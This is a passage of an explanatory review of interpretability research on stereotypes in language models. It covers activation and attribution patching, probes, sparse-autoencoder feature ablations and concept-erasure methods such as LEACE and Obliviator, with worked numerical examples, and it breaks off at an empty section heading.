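Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular part of the model. Researchers run the model on "The man said that" and save its internal values. They then run it on "The nurse said that", but replace the value at one place with the saved one and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The place might be a whole hidden state or the output of an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. If "he" becomes much more likely, the model's choice of pronoun depends on something that differs between the two runs at that place.

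Exact patching takes a separate run for every place and every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let M be a score computed from the output, such as the model's score for "he" minus its score for "she". Let a be the vector at some place in the nurse run, and a′ the vector at the same place in the man run. Then:

exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

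The gradient gives the rate at which M changes when each entry of a changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, produces the gradients for every place. The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at this rate all the way from a to a′. If M initially rises by 2 for each unit of change in an entry, and the patch changes that entry by 0.5, the estimate is 1. If M then rises more slowly, the real effect might be 0.6.

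These errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects, with an R² of 0.27. *AtP* (2024) showed that the method can miss real effects when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, because a small change then has almost no effect even though a large one might. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components. Attribution patching is a good way to find candidates, but researchers should confirm the important ones with exact patching.

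### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to use such interventions to look for a stereotype. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

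Causal mediation analysis divides this effect into an indirect part, which passes through a given neuron, and a direct part, which does not. To measure the indirect effect, researchers leave "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the text to "man" but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse". A neuron with a large indirect effect carries much of the word's influence on the pronoun.

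Vig and colleagues tested neurons on 2,873 sentences about professions and found the largest indirect effects in the word vectors and the first layer above them. They also tested attention heads on the pronoun sentences in WinoBias, where the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. In a small GPT-2 with 144 heads, changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144. A GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no gender effect, so the bias came from training.

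This concentration is weaker evidence of a stored stereotype than it seems. Replacing the word vector for "nurse" with the one for "man" is practically the same as changing the word, so any model that responds to the word will show a strong effect in the word vectors. Many of the heads reduced the measured effect, so the other 134 may include heads that matter but cancel each other out. The effects also appeared in different parts of the model for the two kinds of sentence. Separate tendencies behind the bias could explain this difference, but so could the type of component, since Vig and colleagues studied neurons in one set of sentences and attention heads in the other. *What Changed?* (2022) again found the largest neuron effects in the lowest layers, but the most important heads were in different layers in different models.

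### Biased vectors and biased applications

If a system relied on stereotypes stored in its word vectors, making the vectors more biased should make the system more biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this in hundreds of systems. They measured the bias in a set of word vectors with WEAT, trained a system on the vectors either to work out whom pronouns refer to or to detect hate speech, and measured whether the system performed worse for some groups. They then raised or lowered the bias in the vectors and repeated the process.

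The two measures correlated positively in only a few settings. For English pronouns, the correlation was moderate with word2vec vectors but absent with fastText, a related method that also uses fragments of words. For hate speech in English and Spanish, most comparisons showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one.

WEAT is an imperfect measure, which might explain the original result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) pointed out that the vector tests and the application tests often measured different biases. It repeated the comparison with words taken from the application datasets and found moderate to high correlations for some measures of application bias, but little or none for others. Mismatched words therefore explain some of the original result. The measures that still showed little or no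 correlation suggest that a system can learn to rely on a bias in its vectors or to ignore it. A language model trains its vectors and later layers together, which might link the two more closely than in these systems.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the connections between components that make models continue prompts about "us" more positively than prompts about "them". In two GPT-2 models and two Llama models, the connections that attribution patching scored highest were mostly in the middle and late layers. Keeping only the top 30 connections preserved a substantial part of the bias. But positivity towards "us" and negativity towards "them" relied on only partly overlapping connections, and the important connections changed after fine-tuning. These results fit several context-dependent tendencies better than a single stored item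 used for every prompt, although errors in attribution patching could account for some of the instability.

### Where stereotypes are readable and where they have influence

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) combines probes, attribution patching and the removal of individual features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Its questions come from MBBQ, a test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

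In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model must identify who was not comfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version gives no clue, but Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When another version added that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish, but still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

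The researchers used only questions with a clue against the stereotype for the probes. They attached either the correct answer or the stereotyped one, averaged the hidden states over the whole text, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds of text apart. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. Stronger limits on the size of the probe's weights lowered the scores but did not move the peak to another layer.

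The study used attribution patching to estimate how much the hidden state at each layer affected the model's preference for the correct answer over its strongest competitor. One comparison was between texts with and without the clue, and another was between answers that contradicted the stereotype and answers that fitted it.

| Model | Number of layers | Best average probe score | Layer of best score | Influence detectable from | Distance between peaks, as share of model depth |
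|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.845 | 15 | layer 11 | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.894 | 21–23 | layer 17 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.899 | 21–23 | layer 17 | 48% |

The probe scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, and chance is about 0.5. In all three models, the estimated influence was greatest at the final layer, well after the layer where the probes did best. Probe scores also peaked in the middle layers of OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, but the peak was much weaker and the best average score was 0.606.

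### What the gap can and cannot establish

The model may begin to use a stereotype while the information is still becoming easier to read. In Llama, influence was already detectable at layer 11, before the probes reached their best score at layer 15, and the order was the same in Qwen and Gemma. The distance between the peaks therefore does not mean that the model first assembles a stereotype and starts to use it a third or half of the way further up.

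A peak at the final layer also results partly from the method, because the model computes its answer from the hidden state there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a late peak in a study of how models recall facts. If researchers replaced the hidden states of every token, exact patching would give the same result at every layer, because the later layers would compute only from the replacement. Any difference between layers would then come from the approximation. If they replaced only the last token's state, a late peak would show when information reaches the position where the model answers. The model could have used the stereotype earlier, at the word "grandfather", and passed on only the result.

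Gradients may also underestimate the importance of the middle layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) restored hidden states and found that the middle layers were important for recalling facts. A gradient method, though not the one Tumurchuluun and colleagues used, gave scattered results that did not show this. Gradient estimates should be most accurate at the final layer, because little computation follows it that could make the output respond nonlinearly.

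The probes may not have detected stored stereotypes. In every text given to them, the stereotyped answer contradicted the clue and the other answer agreed with it. A probe could score well by detecting that an answer conflicts with the text, even if the model had no stored link between old people and trouble with phones. It could also learn which answer words usually go with the stereotype, such as words for older people in the questions about age. The test with shuffled labels rules out a probe that only fits noise, but it doesn't rule out one that relies on either of these patterns.

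A better test would add texts in which the clue supports the stereotype, so that the stereotyped answer is correct half the time. A probe that still separated stereotyped answers from the rest could not be relying on whether the answers were correct. Even then, the probe would be applied to texts that already contained an answer, while the representational explanation requires a link that is present before the answer and helps to produce it.

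The attribution experiment also compared different texts than the probe experiment did. Adding a clue changes the information the model has about the grandson, while changing the attached answer changes the claim in the text, so the two peaks may concern different information. The study is still good evidence that the layer where a probe works best does not reliably show where a change will most affect the output. It is weak evidence about where, or whether, the model stores a stereotype.

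### Individual features

Tumurchuluun and colleagues next used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller pieces of the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Each number is the strength of one feature, and each feature adds its own fixed direction to the rebuilt vector. Engineers train it to rebuild vectors accurately while using few features at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as kinship words or mentions of depression. To ablate a feature, researchers set its number to zero and let the model continue from the rebuilt vector.

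For each ambiguous question, the researchers compared the features active at a stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", with those active at the alternative, "grandson". For each social category, layer and part of the layer, they kept the three features whose activity differed most. Of the features they kept from Llama-Scope, a set of features for Llama, 139 already had descriptions, and 123 of these matched the right category. The features included ones for old age, gendered pronouns, family roles and body weight.

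Most of these are features for groups and related subjects, rather than for links such as the one between old age and trouble with phones. The method favoured such features, because "grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age whether or not a stereotype is involved, so the result is only weak evidence that the model stores groups but not stereotypes.

The researchers then ablated features one at a time, using only those of the residual stream, the running hidden state that each layer receives and adds to. They measured the change on SHADES, another stereotype test, in English, Spanish and Dutch. Some ablations reduced bias and others increased it. For Llama-Scope, the average change in the bias score was −0.055, but for disability it was +0.280, towards the stereotype. In two sets trained on several languages, the average change was close to zero.

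The multilingual feature sets for Llama and Qwen are poor tests of what a single feature does, because they are hardly sparse. Llama-Scope uses 50 of its 32,768 features at a time. The multilingual set for Llama uses about 10,800 and the one for Qwen about 26,900, also out of 32,768. With so many features in use, setting one to zero makes little difference to the rebuilt vector.

The researchers tested whether a feature had a general effect by dividing the standard deviation of its effects across languages by their average size. They counted the effect as stable if the result was below 0.5. For example, a feature that changed the bias score by −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages would score 0.2, so its effect would count as stable. They did the same across social categories. In Llama-Scope, 18% of the features had stable effects across languages, compared with 6% to 7% in the other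 three sets. None of the 2,480 features in the four sets had stable effects across categories.

Chance alone could produce much of this contrast. Three random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero would pass the test about 7% to 11% of the time, depending on the version of the standard deviation used. Six such numbers would pass less than 1% of the time, so the test was always harder to pass for the categories, which outnumber the languages. Only the Llama-Scope figure is clearly above what noise would give for three languages.

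The Llama-Scope result is modest evidence that some components serve the same function in several languages, as the representational explanation predicts. The lack of features that work across categories is evidence against a general-purpose component for stereotyping, but neither explanation requires one. There is no reason to expect a stored link between nurses and women to affect judgements about old people. As the researchers acknowledge, ablating one feature at a time can also miss a stereotype that the model stores in several copies.

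### The mixed view

On a mixed view that combines the two explanations, a model represents which group a person belongs to, and the stereotype lies in how later layers use that representation. They might, for example, raise the probability of "lazy" whenever the model represents a writer as Black. This is close to Johnson's account, in which the step from a bias's input to its output need not have content of its own.

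Hu, Li and Gao (2026) conclude in *Tracing the Latent Threads* that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias comes from how a model uses the representation in a task. They asked three models to infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Many of the White patients whose notes mentioned a language spoke Russian. Hu and colleagues found neurons in the last four layers that pointed towards words for each group, and reversed the influence of those tied to each model's most common error. Qwen then correctly answered all the cases it had previously got wrong, Llama about 80% of its own and Mistral 75%.

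The experiment supports the conclusion only weakly. Neurons in the last layers that point towards "Asian" help produce the word "Asian", so reversing them makes that answer less likely, regardless of why the model favoured it. When the wrong answer is "Asian" and only two other options remain, suppressing it will often produce the right one. So the intervention shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they hold a representation of race that the model misuses. Neurons tied to countries and languages, which are closer to the actual clues, had a smaller effect.

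Sun and colleagues' experiment on race blindness in Llama 3 is better evidence for the mixed view, because strengthening the model's representation of race made biased word pairings less common. Bias therefore depends on how the model uses race as well as on whether it represents race.

None of these experiments has isolated a stored link between a group and a trait, so the full representational explanation has no direct support from inside a model. But the late influence that Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured isn't evidence against it, because a stereotype stored in the middle layers and used by later ones would produce the same pattern. The functional explanation can easily accommodate both readable group information and a few components with large effects.

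The mixed view accounts for the most results with the fewest assumptions, but researchers have mostly inferred it from experiments designed for other purposes. A direct test would change how later layers respond to a group while leaving the group just as easy to read. If the stereotyped conclusions disappeared and the model could still use the group correctly in pronouns and translations, the stereotype would lie in how those layers respond. If the conclusions disappeared only when researchers removed a separate pattern linking the group to the trait, the model would have stored the stereotype.

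## Erasure experiments: removing a concept from a model's vectors

Concept erasure changes a model's vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property, such as gender, from them. Some researchers use it to make decisions fairer. Others use it to test whether a model relies on the property. If erasing the property changes the model's output and the edit changed little else, the model was probably using it. Both uses are difficult because gender correlates with so much else in text. A classifier can still recover gender after a light edit, and a more thorough edit also removes information about professions, hobbies and anything else that differs between men and women.

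### Subtracting a gender direction

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors. They estimated a gender direction from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", then subtracted the part of each supposedly neutral word's vector that lay along that direction. For example, if the direction has length 1 and its dot product with the vector for "nurse" is 0.3, subtracting 0.3 times the direction from that vector reduces the dot product to 0.

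Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that subtracting the gender direction from word vectors mostly hid the bias. Words that had leaned towards women before the subtraction still clustered together afterwards, as did words that had leaned towards men. "Nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to "receptionist" and "midwife". We would expect this from indirect co-occurrence, since these words tend to appear alongside many of the same other words.

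Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues responded in 2020 with iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until they failed. The method hides gender better, but every round removes a direction that may also carry other information. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used the method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text. After 20 rounds, a classifier could still do better than guessing, even though the method had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method.

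### When linear classifiers fail

Whether a concept has been erased depends on which classifiers are used to look for it. Vectors are said to guard a concept against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can predict the concept from them with a lower average loss than a constant guess, which ignores the vectors. Linear guardedness means that this holds for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which score a vector by a weighted sum of its entries.

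Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept from a model's vectors with lower convex loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. For gender, this means the average vector for women must equal the average vector for men.

Half of the proof shows that if women and men have the same mean vector, no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. The usual losses are convex, so a classifier's average loss over a group is at least as high as its loss on the group's average score. Because the classifier is linear, that average score is the score of the group's mean vector. Women and men therefore have the same average score, and guessing that score every time does at least as well as the classifier.

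The other half shows that equal means are necessary. If the means differ, adding a small weight along the difference between them to a constant classifier lowers its cross-entropy loss, so the constant classifier was not the best available.

The mean vectors for each gender are equal exactly when the gender label has zero covariance with every entry of the vector. An engineer can therefore measure the covariance and remove it, instead of training one classifier after another as in iterative projection.

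### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits give the classes equal means, including the useless one of replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its title, makes the smallest change that works, as measured by the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. It considers only affine edits, which multiply a vector by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. The edit has three steps:

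1. **Whiten.** Subtract the overall mean, then stretch and rotate the space until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
2. **Project.** Find the directions in this whitened space that correlate with the concept, and remove each vector's component along them. A concept with two classes has one such direction, and a concept with k classes has at most k − 1.
3. **Unwhiten.** Reverse the stretching and rotation, so that what remains keeps its original proportions, and add the mean back.

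As a formula, with μ for the mean, W for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for the matrix that reverses it, and P for the projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept:

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Whitening matters because the entries of a vector correlate with one another. Earlier methods removed the unwanted direction with an orthogonal projection, which generally moves the vectors further than necessary, even though it seems like the smallest possible change. LEACE usually uses an oblique projection instead. It needs only means and covariances, so it requires no training.

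### A worked example

Suppose a vector has two entries, Z for gender and Y for profession. Let Z be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let Y be +1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer. Each value is equally common, and the correlation between Z and Y is 0.6, so 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are engineers. The mean vector is (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men.

The obvious edit is to set the first entry to zero, leaving (0, Y), much as Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted a gender direction. The means for the two genders are now (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), so a linear classifier can still use profession to guess gender correctly 80% of the time.

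LEACE removes the part of Y that gender predicts as well, and returns (0, Y − 0.6Z):

| Person | Share of people | Original vector | Second entry after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Woman, engineer | 10% | (1, −1) | −1.6 |
| Man, nurse | 10% | (−1, 1) | 1.6 |
| Man, engineer | 40% | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The mean for women is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and the mean for men is also 0. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for an edit that removes the difference between the means by orthogonal projection.

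A logistic regression trained on these numbers can do no better than giving everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. The guarantee covers only the loss, so a rule chosen by hand can still predict gender. Guessing "woman" for each positive number would be right 80% of the time, because the sign gives the profession. Ordinary training does not find this rule because the exceptions lie four times as far from zero as the typical cases, so a linear classifier that followed the rule would be most confident about the people it got wrong.

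A nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly. In ascending order, the four values belong to a woman, a man, a woman and a man, so three cut-off points separate them. LEACE has removed no information in this example, since the four vectors are still different from one another. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows the same weakness with four points in a plane, where a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE.

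### Gender in BERT's vectors

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. They ran the biographies through BERT, took one vector per biography from the last layer, and erased gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance.

They also trained a logistic regression to predict profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% after the erasure. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions, then combined the differences for all 28 professions into a root-mean-square gap. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the classifier's advantage for women in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

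When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, even though the new classifier was linear and the vectors were linearly guarded.

The worked example suggests why. Women and men have the same mean overall, so a linear classifier can't use these numbers to predict gender in the whole population. But among nurses, the women are at 0.4 and the men at 1.6, so a linear classifier can still treat women and men in the same profession differently. When professions have different shares of women, equal overall means usually require unequal means within professions. Achieving linear guardedness may therefore do little to equalize error rates.

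### What complete erasure must cost

To defeat every classifier, the erased vector must be statistically independent of gender. Call it R. Independence limits how much R can reveal about profession:

I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; Y, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; Y | Z) = I(R; Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. The first step holds because R contains at least as much information about profession and gender together as about profession alone. The next step splits that information into what R contains about gender and what it adds about profession when gender is already known. The first part is zero because R is independent of gender. The second part can't exceed H(Y | Z), the remaining uncertainty about profession given gender.

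In the example, profession alone has an entropy of 1 bit. It splits 80–20 among women and 20–80 among men, so its entropy given gender is 0.72 bits. Completely erasing gender must therefore remove at least 0.28 bits of information about profession, which is the mutual information between the two. Ignoring such an association in training raises a model's loss by the same amount.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves a broader version, in which the information R contains about the whole original vector X is at most H(X | Z). In this example the ceiling is again 0.72 bits, because the vector contains only gender and profession. The paper also describes edits that reach the ceiling when every group's vectors have the same set of probabilities, in any order. The example meets this condition because each gender has one vector with a probability of 80% and another with 20%. The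 edit gives female nurses and male engineers one shared vector, and female engineers and male nurses another.

That result is independent of gender and keeps 0.72 bits, but it contains no information about profession. It shows only whether a person has the typical job for their gender, and exactly half of the people with typical jobs are nurses. Preserving as much information as possible can therefore still remove all the information about profession.

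An edit designed to keep profession does better, but it can't reach 0.72 bits either. The best one marks every woman engineer and every man nurse with their true profession, does the same for a random quarter of the women nurses and men engineers, and marks everyone else "unknown". Within each gender, 20% of people are then marked "nurse", 20% "engineer" and 60% "unknown", so the marks are independent of gender. They reveal the profession of 40% of people, and the rest are equally likely to be nurses or engineers. This edit keeps 0.4 bits of information about profession and allows 70% accuracy, down from 100%. No edit that is independent of gender can do better on either measure.

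### Erasure that resists nonlinear classifiers

Nobody can calculate the best edit this way for vectors with several hundred entries, so researchers train an eraser. They then train strong classifiers on the erased vectors to see what the classifiers can still recover.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) extends the idea behind LEACE from means to whole distributions. Its method, LEOPARD, searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the vectors for women and men are as hard to tell apart as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the method usually works better with LEACE as a first step. Because LEOPARD only projects vectors onto fewer dimensions, it preserves distances within the space it keeps. However, it may have to discard many dimensions to remove a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

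*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that reshapes the vectors gradually. It trains a small neural network to reduce a measure of dependence between the vectors and gender. The measure adds up correlations between the gender label and smooth functions of the vector, including curved ones. With suitable functions, it is zero only when the vectors and gender are fully independent. Obliviator also trains the network to keep the new vectors dependent on the original ones and, in a supervised version, on the profession labels. A second step makes the useful information easier to find, and then both steps repeat on the resulting vectors.

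*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to erase gender from a vector. One network compresses the vector into a code, and another rebuilds the vector from the code plus the person's gender. Training reduces both the rebuilding error and the dependence between code and gender. Because the second network receives the gender separately, the code can leave it out without making the rebuilding harder. After training, the code serves as the erased vector.

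On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, where always guessing "man" gives an accuracy of about 54%, the results near full erasure were:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
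| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues, who used different classifiers, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The Obliviator figures also come from the developers of a competing method. Still, the autoencoder's 13-point lead over the supervised version of Obliviator is large, especially since the autoencoder did not use profession labels.

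No erasure method is best on every dataset. Saillenfest and Lemberger also erased race from vectors for tweets, using race labels based on the tweets' dialect. LEOPARD lowered accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2%, but it also lowered accuracy at predicting sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM, an older nonlinear method, lowered race accuracy further, to 53.7%, while keeping sentiment accuracy higher, at 73.9%.

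Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with earlier methods on Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets, one used to predict sentiment and the other to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. With BERT's original vectors, the best earlier method on each dataset left accuracy at predicting gender or race 8 to 12 points above chance. With vectors from a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, it left accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance in every case.

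These figures depend on how thoroughly researchers search for the remaining information. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from ten classifiers, and their tests show why this is necessary. After they applied a simplified version of their eraser, neural network classifiers predicted gender at chance level, but a support vector machine still reached about 80% accuracy. The vectors still contained information about gender that the neural networks had failed to detect. Failure by every classifier tested is therefore always weaker evidence than a proof that the vectors are independent of gender.

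### Is the cost in the model or in the world?

Akbari and colleagues also erased gender from the vectors of GPT-2, a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. GPT-2's results were similar to BERT's, but the two newer models lost less accuracy at predicting profession. When the erasure method could use profession labels, the DeepSeek vectors lost only a little accuracy. The researchers conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

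This is compatible with the bound, because the experiments measured accuracy rather than information. If men and women have different jobs, completely erasing gender has to destroy information about profession, however capable the model. But accuracy counts only whether the most likely answer is right. Suppose a classifier gives a biography a 70% probability of belonging to a surgeon and 30% to a nurse. If erasure changes these to 60% and 40%, the classifier has lost information, but its answer and its accuracy are the same.

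Independence also limits accuracy, to 70% in the worked example. A classifier has to lose accuracy only if it starts above the limit. Suppose there are as many men as women, and 20% of the men would have to change profession for the two groups to have the same mix of jobs. The limit would then be 90%, and a classifier that was right 80% of the time might lose no accuracy. So Akbari and colleagues can be right that the drop in accuracy varies with the model, even though the data set a minimum for the loss of information.

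Another of their experiments shows the effect of the data directly, by changing only the sample and keeping the same model, DeepMoji, which learned from emojis in tweets. In the balanced sample, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African American English. In the most skewed sample, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, this gives a correlation of 0.6, the same as in the worked example.

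| African American English among happy / sad tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After lowering race accuracy to 55% | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.3 |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |

The model was the same throughout, so its learned dependencies can't explain why the loss grew from less than 1 point to more than 14. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growth to the skewed samples, which they say distort the estimate of the true dependence between race and the vectors. That explanation is fair if the aim is to erase race for the whole population. Within the skewed sample, though, race and sentiment are related, and the bound implies that removing one must remove part of the other.

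How much profession accuracy survives also depends on the erasure method. With the same model and dataset, Simai and colleagues kept about 74% accuracy where Obliviator kept 56% to 61%, so much of Obliviator's loss in accuracy on BERT was due to the method itself. Their tests also only partly confirm the advantage of stronger models. On the DeepSeek vectors, Obliviator's profession accuracy ranged from 50% to 70% depending on the version, and the lowest result was below the 56% minimum for BERT.

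The guarantee for the autoencoder depends on the assumption that a vector combines gender with another, independent factor. In the worked example, that factor is whether a person has the typical job for their gender, rather than the job itself. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and they simulated what happens when it fails. They made a concept depend more and more strongly on one of three hidden quantities, then erased the concept. Classifiers never predicted the erased concept better than chance, and the two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. Erasing a concept therefore also removes information that overlaps with it.

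### Erasing part of speech from every layer

Most of these experiments end with a classifier, so they don't show whether a language model still works after the edit. Belrose and colleagues tested this by using LEACE to erase part of speech from the input of every layer in seven LLaMA and Pythia models, then having the models predict text. An edit to one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so they fitted the edits in order from the first layer.

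As a control, they erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They also tried SAL, an older method that removes the concept but changes the vectors more. The losses below are in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | No erasure | Random subspaces | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
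|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, which means that the typical probability of the correct next byte fell from 62% to 30%. Perplexity, which grows exponentially with the loss, rose sharply in every model. Erasing random subspaces made almost no difference except in the smallest model. This contrast is good evidence that the models depend on the directions that encode part of speech.

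The size of the effect is harder to interpret. After LEACE, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make predictions this bad if the model still has its other information. More likely, the later layers received vectors unlike any in training and processed them poorly. The random control does not fully correct for this, because random directions may carry much less of the vectors' variation than directions that separate nouns from verbs. The gap between LEACE and SAL also supports this explanation, since both hide part of speech from linear classifiers but one damages predictions far more.

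An experiment on single layers of BERT agrees with the earlier evidence that information can be readable in one place and used in another. Erasing part of speech had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Earlier erasure by iterative projection had its largest effect at layer 6, but that method also removed hundreds of dimensions, so the damage there may have had little to do with part of speech.

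### Gender is not a stereotype about gender

Part of speech is a broad property that affects nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues say that the method still needs to be tested on much narrower concepts, to check whether behaviour changes as expected. A profession classifier is a poor substitute for these tests, because a language model uses the same vectors for thousands of tasks, and an eraser that preserves information about profession may harm any of the others. Removing demographic directions from a working chat model is a more direct test.

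Simai and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue biographies and used their autoencoder to switch the gender in its final hidden state. Replacing the whole state made the model favour words of the other gender 99.2% of the time at the first step, but doing this for every token raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97, because small errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions accumulated. Adding only the difference between the autoencoder's two gender versions of the state raised perplexity to 2.46, and the model still favoured the other gender 89.5% of the time. A classifier could predict the person's profession from the altered state about as well as before. The experiment shows that gender in the last layer can be changed with little harm to fluency, but it switched gender instead of deleting it and did not measure stereotypes.

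Erasing gender completely would remove more than the stereotype. A model needs gender to continue "My brother is a nurse" with "he", and it would lose this legitimate use along with its tendency to write "she" after "nurse". Removing only the stereotype would require weakening the inference from "nurse" to "woman" while preserving the one from "brother" to "man". None of these methods distinguishes the two, because they take a gender label for each text and remove whatever predicts it.

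Successfully erasing gender from a model's vectors reveals little about how the model holds a stereotype. If a vector is fully independent of gender, any decision that depends only on that vector will, on average, be the same for women and men. This is true whether later layers would have used a stored stereotype about women or reached a conclusion from gender without one, because erasure removes the input that both mechanisms need. A language model's decisions may still differ by gender, since later layers also use the vectors of other tokens, any of which might still contain the person's gender.

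## Removal experiments on whole models: what happens to capability

A classifier that reads erased vectors has one job, whereas a language model uses its vectors for everything it writes. To learn what removal costs a working model, researchers edit it or switch off some of its parts, then measure its bias and its capability. "Capability" can mean four different things here:

- average prediction loss, or how well the model predicts ordinary text
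- scores on general benchmarks, such as exam questions and grammar tests
- performance on tasks that legitimately need information about groups, such as working out whom "she" refers to, translating into a language with grammatical gender, or recognising that Anna is usually a woman's name
- behaviour towards other groups, since an edit aimed at gender might change how the model treats race or religion

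An edit can leave one of these intact while badly damaging another.

### Average prediction loss

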